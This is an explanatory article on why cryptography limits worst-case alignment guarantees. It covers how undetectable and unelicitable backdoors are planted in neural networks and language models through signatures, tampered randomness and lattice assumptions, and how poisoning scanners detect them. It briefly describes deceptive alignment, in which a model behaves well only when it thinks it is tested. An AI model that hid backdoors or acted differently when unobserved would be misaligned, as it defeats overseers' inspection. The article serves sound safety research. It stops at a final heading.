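# Cryptographic limits on worst-case guarantees for AI alignment

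## Worst-case guarantees and the cryptography needed to discuss them

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of its practical work is testing, in which researchers give a model many inputs and examine its outputs. A more demanding aim is a worst-case guarantee, a claim that holds for every input or every model in a stated class. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there are machine learning models that no practical amount of inspection after training can certify as never misbehaving. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a model can leave a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs and normally on almost all others.

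### What a million tests establish

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on one input in every 10^18, and a tester draws a million inputs at random. The chance of finding the fault is about one in a trillion. After a million clean results, the tester can correctly conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below roughly three in a million. This bound applies to the average case, meaning inputs drawn from some distribution, and cannot show that the rate is zero. At a million tests a second, the tester would need more than 20,000 years for a 50 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

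For many purposes the average-case claim is enough. If the same model answers a billion random queries a day, its users can expect to wait over two million years for the first harmful answer. But a person who chooses the inputs and knows one that fails can send it on the first day. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure accuracy on customer records it has held back, but random spot checks miss behaviour on inputs that are rare in the data. The company could have built the classifier to approve any application in which a few low-order digits of the requested amount have the right values, and could then charge applicants for working out those values. A trigger is an input, or a change to an input, that activates a backdoor, and the backdoor key is the secret that lets its holder turn inputs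 into triggers.

Rare failures could also arise without an attacker. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because it reasons that it is in training, but would act differently elsewhere. Such a model would misbehave on exactly the inputs that don't look like tests, so good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it would behave on those inputs.

### The cryptographic vocabulary

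Cryptographers have long had to reason about opponents who hide things on purpose, and their definitions carry over to machine learning models almost unchanged.

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the problem. Sorting n names is efficient, but trying every n-digit PIN is not, because it can take 10^n attempts. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. The chance of guessing an n-bit key in one attempt is 2^−n, which is negligible. A chance of 1/n^10 is not negligible, because an efficient algorithm can repeat an attempt n^10 times.

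Two distributions P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. In symbols, for every efficient algorithm A that looks at a sample Z and outputs 0 or 1, the difference

|Pr[A(Z) = 1, with Z from P] − Pr[A(Z) = 1, with Z from Q]|

is negligible. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, supplies the usual example. From a seed of 256 bits it can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 strings that are a million bits long. Somebody with unlimited time could try every seed and see that the strings are nothing like coin flips. An efficient observer, if the generator is a good one, sees no difference.

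Most of this depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) informally describes a one-way function as a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given f(x) for a random x, it is intractable to find any x′ with f(x′) = f(x). Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate because ordinary computers appear to be very slow at recovering the primes from the product. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that neither encryption nor electronic signatures would be possible without one-way functions.

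A digital signature scheme consists of algorithms for generating a pair of keys, signing a message with the secret key, and checking a signature with the public key. The scheme is secure if someone who has the public key, and valid signatures on any messages of their choosing, still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. For example, a phone may install an update only after checking the manufacturer's signature. Anyone can take the phone apart and read the public key, but this doesn't help them forge an update. One-way functions are enough to build such schemes, a result from around 1990 that Goldwasser and colleagues rely on.

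*Backdoors in ML Models*, MIT lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), distinguishes the two standard kinds of access an inspector may have to a model. With query access, the inspector can submit inputs and read outputs, like a bank that uses its loan classifier through a web interface. With access to the weights, the inspector has the whole model, including every numerical parameter set in training, like a bank that receives the classifier as a file. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient inspector can find it through queries, and white-box undetectable if no efficient inspector can find it even with the model's full description. White-box undetectability is the stronger property because anyone who has the full model can also query it.

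### The form of an impossibility theorem

Most theorems in this area are conditional, because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. This is because if P = NP, every efficiently computable function is easy to reverse. Whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist was a long-standing open question when Bogdanov and Trevisan wrote.

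The theorems therefore state that if an assumption holds, then for every efficient detector there is a model that defeats it. This form alone leaves open that each detector has a different blind spot, so a second detector might catch the model that fooled the first. The results of Goldwasser and colleagues are stronger because they reverse the order of the quantifiers. A single backdooring procedure produces models on which every efficient detector fails. Running a hundred detectors side by side does not help, since together they also count as one efficient detector.

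The proofs work by reduction, showing how any successful detector could be used in an algorithm that breaks the assumption, for instance by forging signatures. If forgery is infeasible, no such detector exists. The argument does not apply to an inspector with unlimited computing time. It is also asymptotic, meaning that it covers what happens as n grows, so a claim about one particular model needs a separate estimate of how much work the best known attack would take. The proofs do not imply that any given model contains a backdoor.

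The safety of the assumptions drew more debate after October 2026, when OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI published the proof along with a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation does not establish that P = NP. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory.

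In November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, whose security depends on the difficulty of problems such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. The results include a quantum algorithm that is asymptotically far faster than earlier ones on some lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack is nowhere near practical, and Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices. The second finding matters more here because one of the backdoors that stay hidden even from someone inspecting the weights depends on the hardness of problems about arbitrary lattices.

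Anthropic and OpenAI have also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, though *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that their joint statement does not name the algorithms. It would therefore be unwise to rest an argument on one particular signature scheme. A theorem that assumes only that one-way functions exist avoids this problem, because an attacker can switch to another scheme if one is broken. The theorem would lose its premise only if every candidate were broken, which would help inspectors but be disastrous for everyone else's security.

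### Undecidability, NP-hardness and cryptographic hardness

Arguments that nobody can certify alignment often start from older results in the theory of computation. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines two of these results with a limit on what finitely many tests can show. Agarwal concludes that no single procedure can be sound (it certifies no misaligned system), complete (it rejects no aligned one) and fast. The older results are correct, but they constrain an inspector less than they seem to.

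Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, states that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. From any program, one can build a second that simulates the first and misbehaves only if the first halts. A perfect detector of misbehaviour would therefore reveal whether the first program halts, which no algorithm can determine for all programs.

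Rice's theorem requires computation with no bound on time or memory. A deployed language model has a limited context window and limited numerical precision, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and somebody with enough time could in principle try them all. Agarwal concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to such models. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that networks only four units wide are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation, if their output can be fed back in as input indefinitely. If they run just once, verifying them is NP-complete, which is hard but decidable.

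NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient algorithm for one would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented a proof that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in that proof. Verifying a network here means deciding whether any permitted input leads to an output in a specified set, which could be the set of harmful outputs. The networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

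The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output counts the formula's true clauses. Finding an input that gives the full count is then the same as finding an assignment that satisfies the formula. But a network accepts any real number, including values between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the 2017 construction failed to exclude these. Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty component with one that outputs zero only when its input is exactly 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer.

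Even so, NP-hardness concerns the worst instances. Once we know which ReLU units are active, verification reduces to a linear programme, which can be solved efficiently. A network with a small, fixed number of ReLU units is therefore easy to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that verification is also just a linear programme if every unit computes the identity function. On other networks, a fast method may still certify part of the input space. Agarwal trained a small network with 32 hidden units and found that one such method certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the area of interest. The method failed safely on the largest regions, returning no verdict.

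Searching for triggers is harder still in the worst case. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks whether a patch of the input can be set, using values from a finite set, to force a chosen classification whatever the rest of the input contains. This problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even with calls to a perfect robustness checker. Wurm distinguishes this result from the cryptographic theorems. Neither implies the other, and a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem may have many easy instances.

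An attacker needs hard instances on demand, together with their solutions. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, illustrates this with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem that Grouse can solve and Gauss cannot. Impagliazzo describes several possible worlds, all compatible with what was then known. In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are intractable to find, so Grouse might spend a week looking for a problem that keeps Gauss busy for a day. In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss cannot solve, but Grouse cannot solve them either. Grouse wins only in worlds where one-way functions exist. There, he picks a random x, computes y = f(x) for a one-way function f, and asks Gauss for any x′ with f(x′) = y, already knowing that x is one answer.

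Someone who plants a backdoor is in Grouse's position. In Heuristica, networks that resist verification would exist, but nobody could produce them in a reasonable amount of time. In Pessiland, a dishonest developer could perhaps hand over a network that nobody can verify, but would know no better than the inspector which inputs trigger the backdoor. If one-way functions exist, the developer can have both a network that is hard to verify and the knowledge of which inputs trigger its backdoor.

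Cryptographic hardness bears most directly on assurance. If NP-hardness were the only obstacle, an inspector could certify the models that the available tools can handle and refuse the rest, which would give developers a reason to build models that are easy to verify. White-box undetectability removes that option, because backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. An efficient inspection that certifies 90 per cent of the honest models also certifies 90 per cent of the backdoored ones, up to a negligible difference, and an inspection strict enough to refuse all the backdoored models would have to refuse practically all the honest ones. The argument assumes that someone built the hard instance deliberately, so it does not automatically carry over to a model that nobody has tampered with.

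## Backdoors that testing cannot find

A dishonest developer can use any secure digital signature scheme to hide a backdoor in any classifier, and customers who can only query the finished model cannot detect it. The proof is short but requires a precise definition of "undetectable". Earlier researchers had mostly used the word for backdoors that existing detectors missed, which led to a contest between new detectors and new attacks.

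### The definition

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparing an honest procedure with a dishonest one. The honest procedure, Train, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h, which sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. The dishonest procedure, Backdoor, takes the same examples and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk. A third algorithm, Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a trigger x′ such that

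‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The number γ limits how far the trigger may be from the original input. All three algorithms must be efficient.

The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers produced by Train and Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable. Black-box undetectability requires this only against testers who can query the classifier but cannot see its weights.

In the bank example, the company, which Goldwasser and colleagues call Snoogle, runs Backdoor in place of Train, keeps the key, and sells "profile cleaning" by running Activate on customers' applications. The bank's accuracy check is an efficient test, so h̃ must pass it about as often as h would. Triggers must therefore also be extremely rare among genuine applications.

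The definition compares h̃ with the classifier Train would have produced. If honest training tends to yield a classifier with serious faults, an undetectably backdoored classifier may have the same faults plus the backdoor. The bank therefore cannot infer from undetectability whether the honestly trained classifier would have been safe.

### From a checksum to a signature

The simplest version of the construction uses no cryptography. Snoogle divides the numbers that make up an input into n groups and secretly picks a random bit for each group. The altered network checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even, and a group matches if the result agrees with its secret bit. If all n groups match, one further value in the input determines the network's answer. Otherwise the network answers as it did before. Snoogle can make any input match by flipping the sign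 of at most one value per group. A tester who doesn't know the bits has a 2^−n chance of matching all the groups with each guess.

With n = 128, a tester who makes 10^12 guesses succeeds with probability 10^12/2^128, or about 3 in 10^27. At a million guesses a second, this would take about 12 days. Guessing at that rate for the age of the universe would raise the probability to only about 1 in 10^15. Choosing the guesses cleverly doesn't help, since each failure rules out only one of the 2^128 possible patterns.

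These figures describe an idealised check that nobody can attack except by guessing. This particular check has a serious weakness, because anyone who knows the grouping can read all the secret bits from a single trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace it with a digital signature. The model treats its input as three parts (w, y, σ), where w is the bulk of the input, y is a single bit that encodes the desired answer, and σ is a space of n bits that can hold a signature. Snoogle generates a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk, and builds vk into the model:

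h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y) under vk;

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

The backdoor key is sk. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle leaves w unchanged, sets y to the answer it wants, signs the pair (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits.

Whether n + 1 bits is a slight change depends on the input. The last four digits of a loan amount allow only 10,000 combinations, and the bank could try them all. A real signature needs hundreds of bits or more, so Snoogle would need a form with more room, such as one that accepts free text or a scanned document. Images have enough room, and Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) implemented the attack for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* by hiding a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains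 about 150,000 colour values, each on a scale of 256 levels. A 512-bit signature would change at most about one in 300 of these values, each by one level.

### Why a successful tester would be a forger

If an efficient tester could tell h̃ from h through queries with advantage ε, someone who knows only the public key vk could use that tester to forge a signature.

1. The forger trains an honest model h and adds the signature check to obtain h̃. This requires no secret, because the check uses only vk.
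2. The forger runs the tester and answers its queries with h̃, first checking whether each query contains a valid signature.
3. Until a query does contain one, h and h̃ give identical answers, and the tester has nothing to go on. It can therefore have an advantage of ε only if it submits a valid signature with probability at least ε.
4. When that happens, the forger copies the signature and stops. Nobody used the secret key to make it, so it is a forgery.

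The forger is efficient if the tester is, and succeeds with probability at least ε. If the signature scheme is secure, ε must be negligible. Secure signature schemes can be built from one-way functions, so the result holds for every training procedure if one-way functions exist, which is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

The argument holds even if the tester knows vk. The forger could give the tester the complete description of h̃, and finding even one input on which h̃ differs from h would still amount to forging a signature. Genuine loan applications also have only a negligible probability of containing valid signatures, since otherwise anyone could forge signatures by collecting applications. The backdoored classifier's accuracy therefore differs only negligibly from the original's.

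### Why seeing triggers does not help anyone make them

Even if the bank catches a thousand customers who bought cleaned profiles, it cannot use their working triggers to make a new one. Each signature covers the rest of the application, so it is invalid in any other application. For the same reason, a customer cannot resell the service. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

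The definition of non-replicability compares two efficient attackers that both have the full description of h̃. One may also request triggers for inputs of its choice. Each attacker tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that h̃ classifies differently, without reusing a trigger it has received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker that receives triggers, some attacker that receives none does equally well, up to a negligible difference. The comparison is necessary because the original classifier may already have weaknesses that anyone can find.

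Goldwasser and colleagues prove the property by showing how an attacker without triggers can simulate one who has them. The first attacker generates a new pair of keys, replaces vk in the model with the new public key, and signs as many triggers as the simulated attacker requests. If the simulated attacker then produced a new trigger with a valid signature, that would be a forgery. Any success must therefore come from a weakness of the original classifier h, and h̃ has the same weakness.

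Non-replicability also limits what defenders can learn from past attacks. The bank may be able to prove from a log of old triggers that a backdoor exists, but it can't use the log to generate new triggers for testing a repair.

### The consequence for certified robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Models without backdoors also have adversarial examples. In their MIT lecture notes, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give a geometric reason for this when the input bits are independent. Even if a classifier errs on only 1 per cent of n-bit inputs, almost every input is within roughly √n bit flips of an error. A signature backdoor can work with far fewer changes and affects every input, but only the key holder can use it.

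Researchers have tried to train classifiers that resist small changes to their inputs, and to certify that no change within a given distance of an input alters the output. Even if Train produces a classifier h with no adversarial examples, Snoogle can deliver a classifier h̃ in which every input has one. A certifier that works by querying classifiers and approves the honest ones will approve the backdoored ones almost as often, and every approval of a backdoored classifier is wrong. Better robust training doesn't help, because the backdoor construction works with any training procedure.

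Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a roadblock for "any conceivable robust learning algorithm". Against certifiers that can read the weights, however, the argument holds only if the training procedure admits a white-box undetectable backdoor. If a training method produces models that an efficient program can prove, from the weights, to be robust within some distance, that program could not certify a model with a backdoor inside that distance. The failure to certify would reveal the backdoor, so no white-box undetectable backdoor of that size can exist for that method. The argument also does not cover certificates based on averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input, because they apply to the averaged classifier and not to the one Snoogle delivered.

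*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) had already used signatures for the opposite purpose, to defend a classifier. In its construction, every genuine input comes with a short signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid. An attacker who alters the input must forge a new signature, which is possible with unlimited computing time but infeasible for an efficient attacker. The paper also proves that such a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers can exist only if some NP problems are hard on average. The gap therefore could not arise in Heuristica, the world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average.

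Similarly, if h is robust, every input to the backdoored classifier h̃ has an adversarial example, but no efficient outsider can find one. A guarantee that no efficient attacker can find a failure might reasonably be enough, since it would cover most real threats, but for h̃ it holds only against outsiders and not against Snoogle.

### What the weights reveal

The signature construction is not white-box undetectable. Ngo and colleagues, for example, built the check as a separate circuit alongside the network, where anyone who opened the model could see it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that inspecting the weights of the original construction easily exposes the verification logic. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a check based on lattice signatures can fit into a network of only four layers, so a deeper model would need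 no extra layers. They thought the result would look more like a naturally trained network, but could not prove that it would deceive an inspector.

An inspector who finds the circuit also finds vk, and can use it to recognise every trigger that arrives but not to make one. The circuit may not prove bad intent, because Ngo and colleagues use the same kind of check to prove ownership of a model, authenticate its users and trace leaked copies. A developer caught with an unexplained signature check could say it was a watermark, although an inspector who could follow the rest of the circuit would see its effect on the output.

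Hiding the circuit takes stronger tools. Or Zamir, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, suggested in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that program obfuscation, which makes code unintelligible without changing what it computes, might conceal the backdoor. The obfuscated code might still look suspicious, but the developer could deny that it hid anything. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) achieves both properties in obfuscated models by combining signatures with a strong form of obfuscation.

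### Noticing a backdoor and finding its trigger

With the signature backdoor, someone who can read the weights can easily notice the backdoor but cannot find a trigger. In 2024 Draguns and co-authors extended this separation between noticing a backdoor and triggering it to transformers, the networks behind large language models. They called their backdoors "unelicitable", meaning that no efficient adversary can find an input that activates them, even with full access to the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and co-authors compiled cryptographic functions directly into the model's weights but did not achieve full white-box undetectability. An inspector might therefore see that something is wrong with such a model but be unable to make it misbehave.

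This is a problem for safety teams that search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour and then train the model to respond differently, because if the search cannot succeed, they have no examples to train on. An unelicitable backdoor may still be easy to notice. The reverse case, a backdoor that can be elicited but not detected, is much less plausible. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that finding a candidate trigger also reveals the backdoor, because the auditor can try the candidate on the model.

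Triggers are much easier to find when the attacker plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that exploits language models' tendency to memorise such examples. The scanner prompts a model with the marker that opens a user's turn, collects the text the model produces under 510 different settings, and looks for recurring strings. It then tests which of these strings disturb the model's attention patterns and outputs as triggers do. It caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence when given a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models on a harder task, in which the trigger made them write insecure code.

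Poisoned models also tend to respond to inexact triggers. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A signature check does not respond to inexact triggers, because a message with one altered bit fails. A developer who builds the check into the weights also doesn't need to train the model on any triggers, so it has none to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

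Khilar tested a method that looks for triggers without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token in the vocabulary, and compares this with the changes in several clean models. On two small language models, the token it ranked highest was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker's training penalised the signal that the method relies on, the method failed on every resulting model, though the backdoors still worked every time.

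*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason why poisoning cannot produce backdoors like those of Draguns and co-authors. The argument covers attackers who convey the trigger rule to the model only through the labels of training examples. If training on these examples produces a working backdoor, the training procedure has learned to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning cannot install it.

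Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. With 10,000 training triggers, the attackers' models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85 to 93 per cent. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both the attackers' and the defenders' models stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than chance, although the attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples.

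The defender in Kaneko's theorem starts with labelled triggers, which might come from investigating an earlier attack. The theorem does not show how to find the first trigger. It also covers only attackers who work through labels, such as an outsider who adds poisoned examples to a training set. A developer who can write to the weights directly, as Draguns and co-authors did, can install rules that no model would learn from examples.

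## Backdoors that cannot be seen in the weights

An inspector who examines the weights of a model with a signature backdoor finds a circuit that honest training would not have produced. To avoid detection, a malicious developer must use the same architecture, training data and training algorithm as an honest one, but can still tamper with the random numbers. Nearly all training uses random numbers, at least to set the initial weights, and nobody expects them to have particular values. Cryptographers know this danger from DUAL EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator that turned out to contain a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that tampering with the random numbers alone can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in two simple kinds of network.

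### Striped randomness

Rahimi and Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a way to train a network with one hidden layer. The developer first draws m random vectors g₁, …, g_m, whose entries are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, and m random numbers b₁, …, b_m between 0 and 1. Each vector turns an input x into a feature,

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of gᵢ and x and adds up the results. The vectors then stay as they are. Training only chooses a weight wᵢ for each feature, and the network's answer is the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

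Adding a fixed vector s to the input gives

φᵢ(x + s) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, s⟩).

A cosine repeats every 2π, so the feature keeps its value if ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is a whole number. If ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is halfway between two whole numbers, the added term is an odd multiple of π and the feature changes sign. A developer who arranges this for every i can flip the network's answer to any input by adding s to it, whatever weights training produces. Goldwasser and colleagues use the half-integer version in their proof, so their backdoor flips answers. In their lecture notes, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues present the whole-number version, in which x and x + s get the same answer even if they are far apart.

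To build either version, the developer picks s in secret and draws the vectors from a distribution called Gaussian pancakes. Along s, the vectors cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers. In other directions, the layers blur together and the vectors look normally distributed. If s has length 200, the layers are 1/200 apart, and more than a thousand of them fit into the range where most of the vectors lie. Someone who knows s can see the layers immediately, but spectral methods, which search for directions in which the weights vary unusually, do not find s.

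The inner products are very close to half-integers but not exactly equal to them, so the flipped sum has a small error. The proof therefore assumes that the weighted sum is never extremely close to zero on a valid input.

The stripes stay hidden, assuming that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve both of two problems on arbitrary lattices. A lattice is the set of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors, like the corners of a tilted grid. The first problem is to estimate, to within a polynomial factor, the length of the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice. The second is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors whose lengths are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient method for telling striped vectors from ordinary ones would yield efficient quantum algorithms for both problems.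 These are the unstructured lattices on which Anthropic found no improved attack in 2026.

The rest of the proof is a reduction. Suppose an efficient inspector could tell a backdoored network from an honest one. Then someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could find out whether they had stripes by using them as g₁, …, g_m, carrying out the rest of the training honestly and giving the result to the inspector. The argument holds even if the inspector sees the training data and the random numbers themselves. A developer could therefore prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still have planted a backdoor, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

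For the stripes to blur, a key s with d entries needs a length of at least 2√d. Goldwasser and colleagues keep triggers small by confining s to a few entries of the input. If the input has a million entries and s touches 1,000 of them, s needs a length of about 63. But the difficulty of the inspector's task then rests on a lattice problem in about 1,000 dimensions instead of a million, so a developer who wants smaller triggers must accept weaker protection against detection.

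Unlike a signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who captures an input and its backdoored version can subtract the first from the second to get s, which works on every other input too. The pair would also show that the developer planted the backdoor, because s has a nearly half-integer inner product with every vector in the hidden layer, which would practically never happen by chance. The backdoor also works only if the hidden layer stays as the developer drew it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it could survive further training that adjusts those vectors, as ordinary training does.

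### Sparse directions in a ReLU network

The other network that Goldwasser and colleagues backdoored has a single layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) for a random normal vector gᵢ, and the network answers +1 if the average over all units exceeds a threshold. The dishonest developer draws the vectors with some extra variance along a secret direction ν, which has only a few non-zero entries. Their covariance is then I + θνν^T instead of the identity matrix I, where θ is the size of the extra variance. Adding a multiple of ν to an input spreads out the inner products more, which raises the average because ReLU keeps only the positive values. The backdoor can only turn a −1 into a +1, which would be enough for a developer who wants to sell loan approvals.

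Detecting the extra variance is an instance of the sparse PCA problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The hardness of sparse PCA follows from a conjecture about planted cliques. In a random graph on n points, each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Someone may then have picked k of the points and joined them all to one another. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell whether this happened if k is much smaller than √n. The margin of safety is smaller than for lattices, because trying all groups of about 2 log n points solves the planted clique problem in roughly n^(log n) steps, whereas the best known algorithms for the lattice problems take exponential time.

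The guarantee is also weaker in form because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, the inspector's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. This hardly matters for a single model. A supplier who sells many models with the same kind of backdoor runs a greater risk of detection, since an inspector with advantage ε can expect to notice the pattern after examining roughly 1/ε² independent models.

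### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor can still be useless, because outsiders may be able to do the same things without the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) therefore measures a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can achieve with the best any efficient outsider can achieve. If the strength is 1 or less, the key gives its holder no advantage.

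The random Fourier backdoor fails by this measure. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that its strength is below 1, meaning that an efficient outsider can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The scale of the features may explain this. In an honest network, the features of two inputs a distance r apart have a correlation of exp(−2π²r²), which is below 10^−34 at r = 2, and the key's length is always at least 2. A random shift of the same length therefore leaves every feature almost uncorrelated with its original value, and an outsider who tries a few such shifts will probably see the answer change.

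This weakens what the backdoor implies for certified robustness. If outsiders can efficiently find adversarial examples in the backdoored networks, the same search must also succeed on honest ones, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Honest networks of this kind are then not robust at that distance, and a correct certifier would have refused them anyway. The undetectability theorem still holds, but attackers would not need the backdoor key to find adversarial examples.

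The ReLU network has a similar problem. With many units, the average in an honest network depends almost entirely on the length of the input. For an input of length 1 and a backdoor with θ = 1, the key holder can roughly triple the average by adding a shift of length 2 along ν. An outsider can triple it by multiplying the whole input by 3, which is also a shift of length 2. The key holder has a modest advantage, because the shift along ν changes only a few entries while the outsider's changes all of them. This advantage is much smaller than the gap between someone who can sign and someone who has to forge.

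### Collisions in a compressing layer

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to build a backdoor whose key is demonstrably valuable, in networks with more than one hidden layer. They place three constraints on the network:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by an m-by-n matrix A with independent standard normal entries. Here m is much smaller than n, and training never changes A.
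- The remaining layers, which training may change, are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each constraint has some basis in practice. Engineers use random matrices to compress data because, as Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed, such matrices approximately preserve distances. Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01, is bi-Lipschitz. Some researchers limit how far their networks can stretch distances to make the networks more robust.

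The backdoor key is a vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1 and for which Az is extremely close to zero. For any input x, A(x + z) = Ax + Az, so the first layer produces almost the same output for x and x + z. The later layers cannot amplify the difference much, so the network's final outputs are also nearly identical. The backdoor therefore produces collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with almost the same output, rather than flipping answers. A collision could let an altered image pass as a match for the original in a system that compares images by their outputs.

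Strength now has an exact definition. It is the smallest output distance that an efficient outsider can achieve with any pair of different inputs, divided by the largest output distance between x and x + z for any x. Under the assumption that worst-case lattice problems are hard, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

ignoring small factors, where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The lower limit in the bi-Lipschitz constraint matters here. It ensures that anyone who finds a collision in the whole network has also found one in A, which would contradict the lattice assumption.

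Suppose the inputs are colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so that n is about 150,000, and the first layer compresses them to m = 1,000 numbers. Then 2^(n/m) is about 10^45. Ten layers of leaky ReLU with the usual factor of 0.01 could reduce this by a factor of up to 10^20, and √(nm) reduces it by another factor of 10^4. That leaves a strength of roughly 10^21, apart from unknown constants. The compression ratio has the largest effect, since each unit added to n/m doubles the strength.

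### Why unlimited computing power does not help

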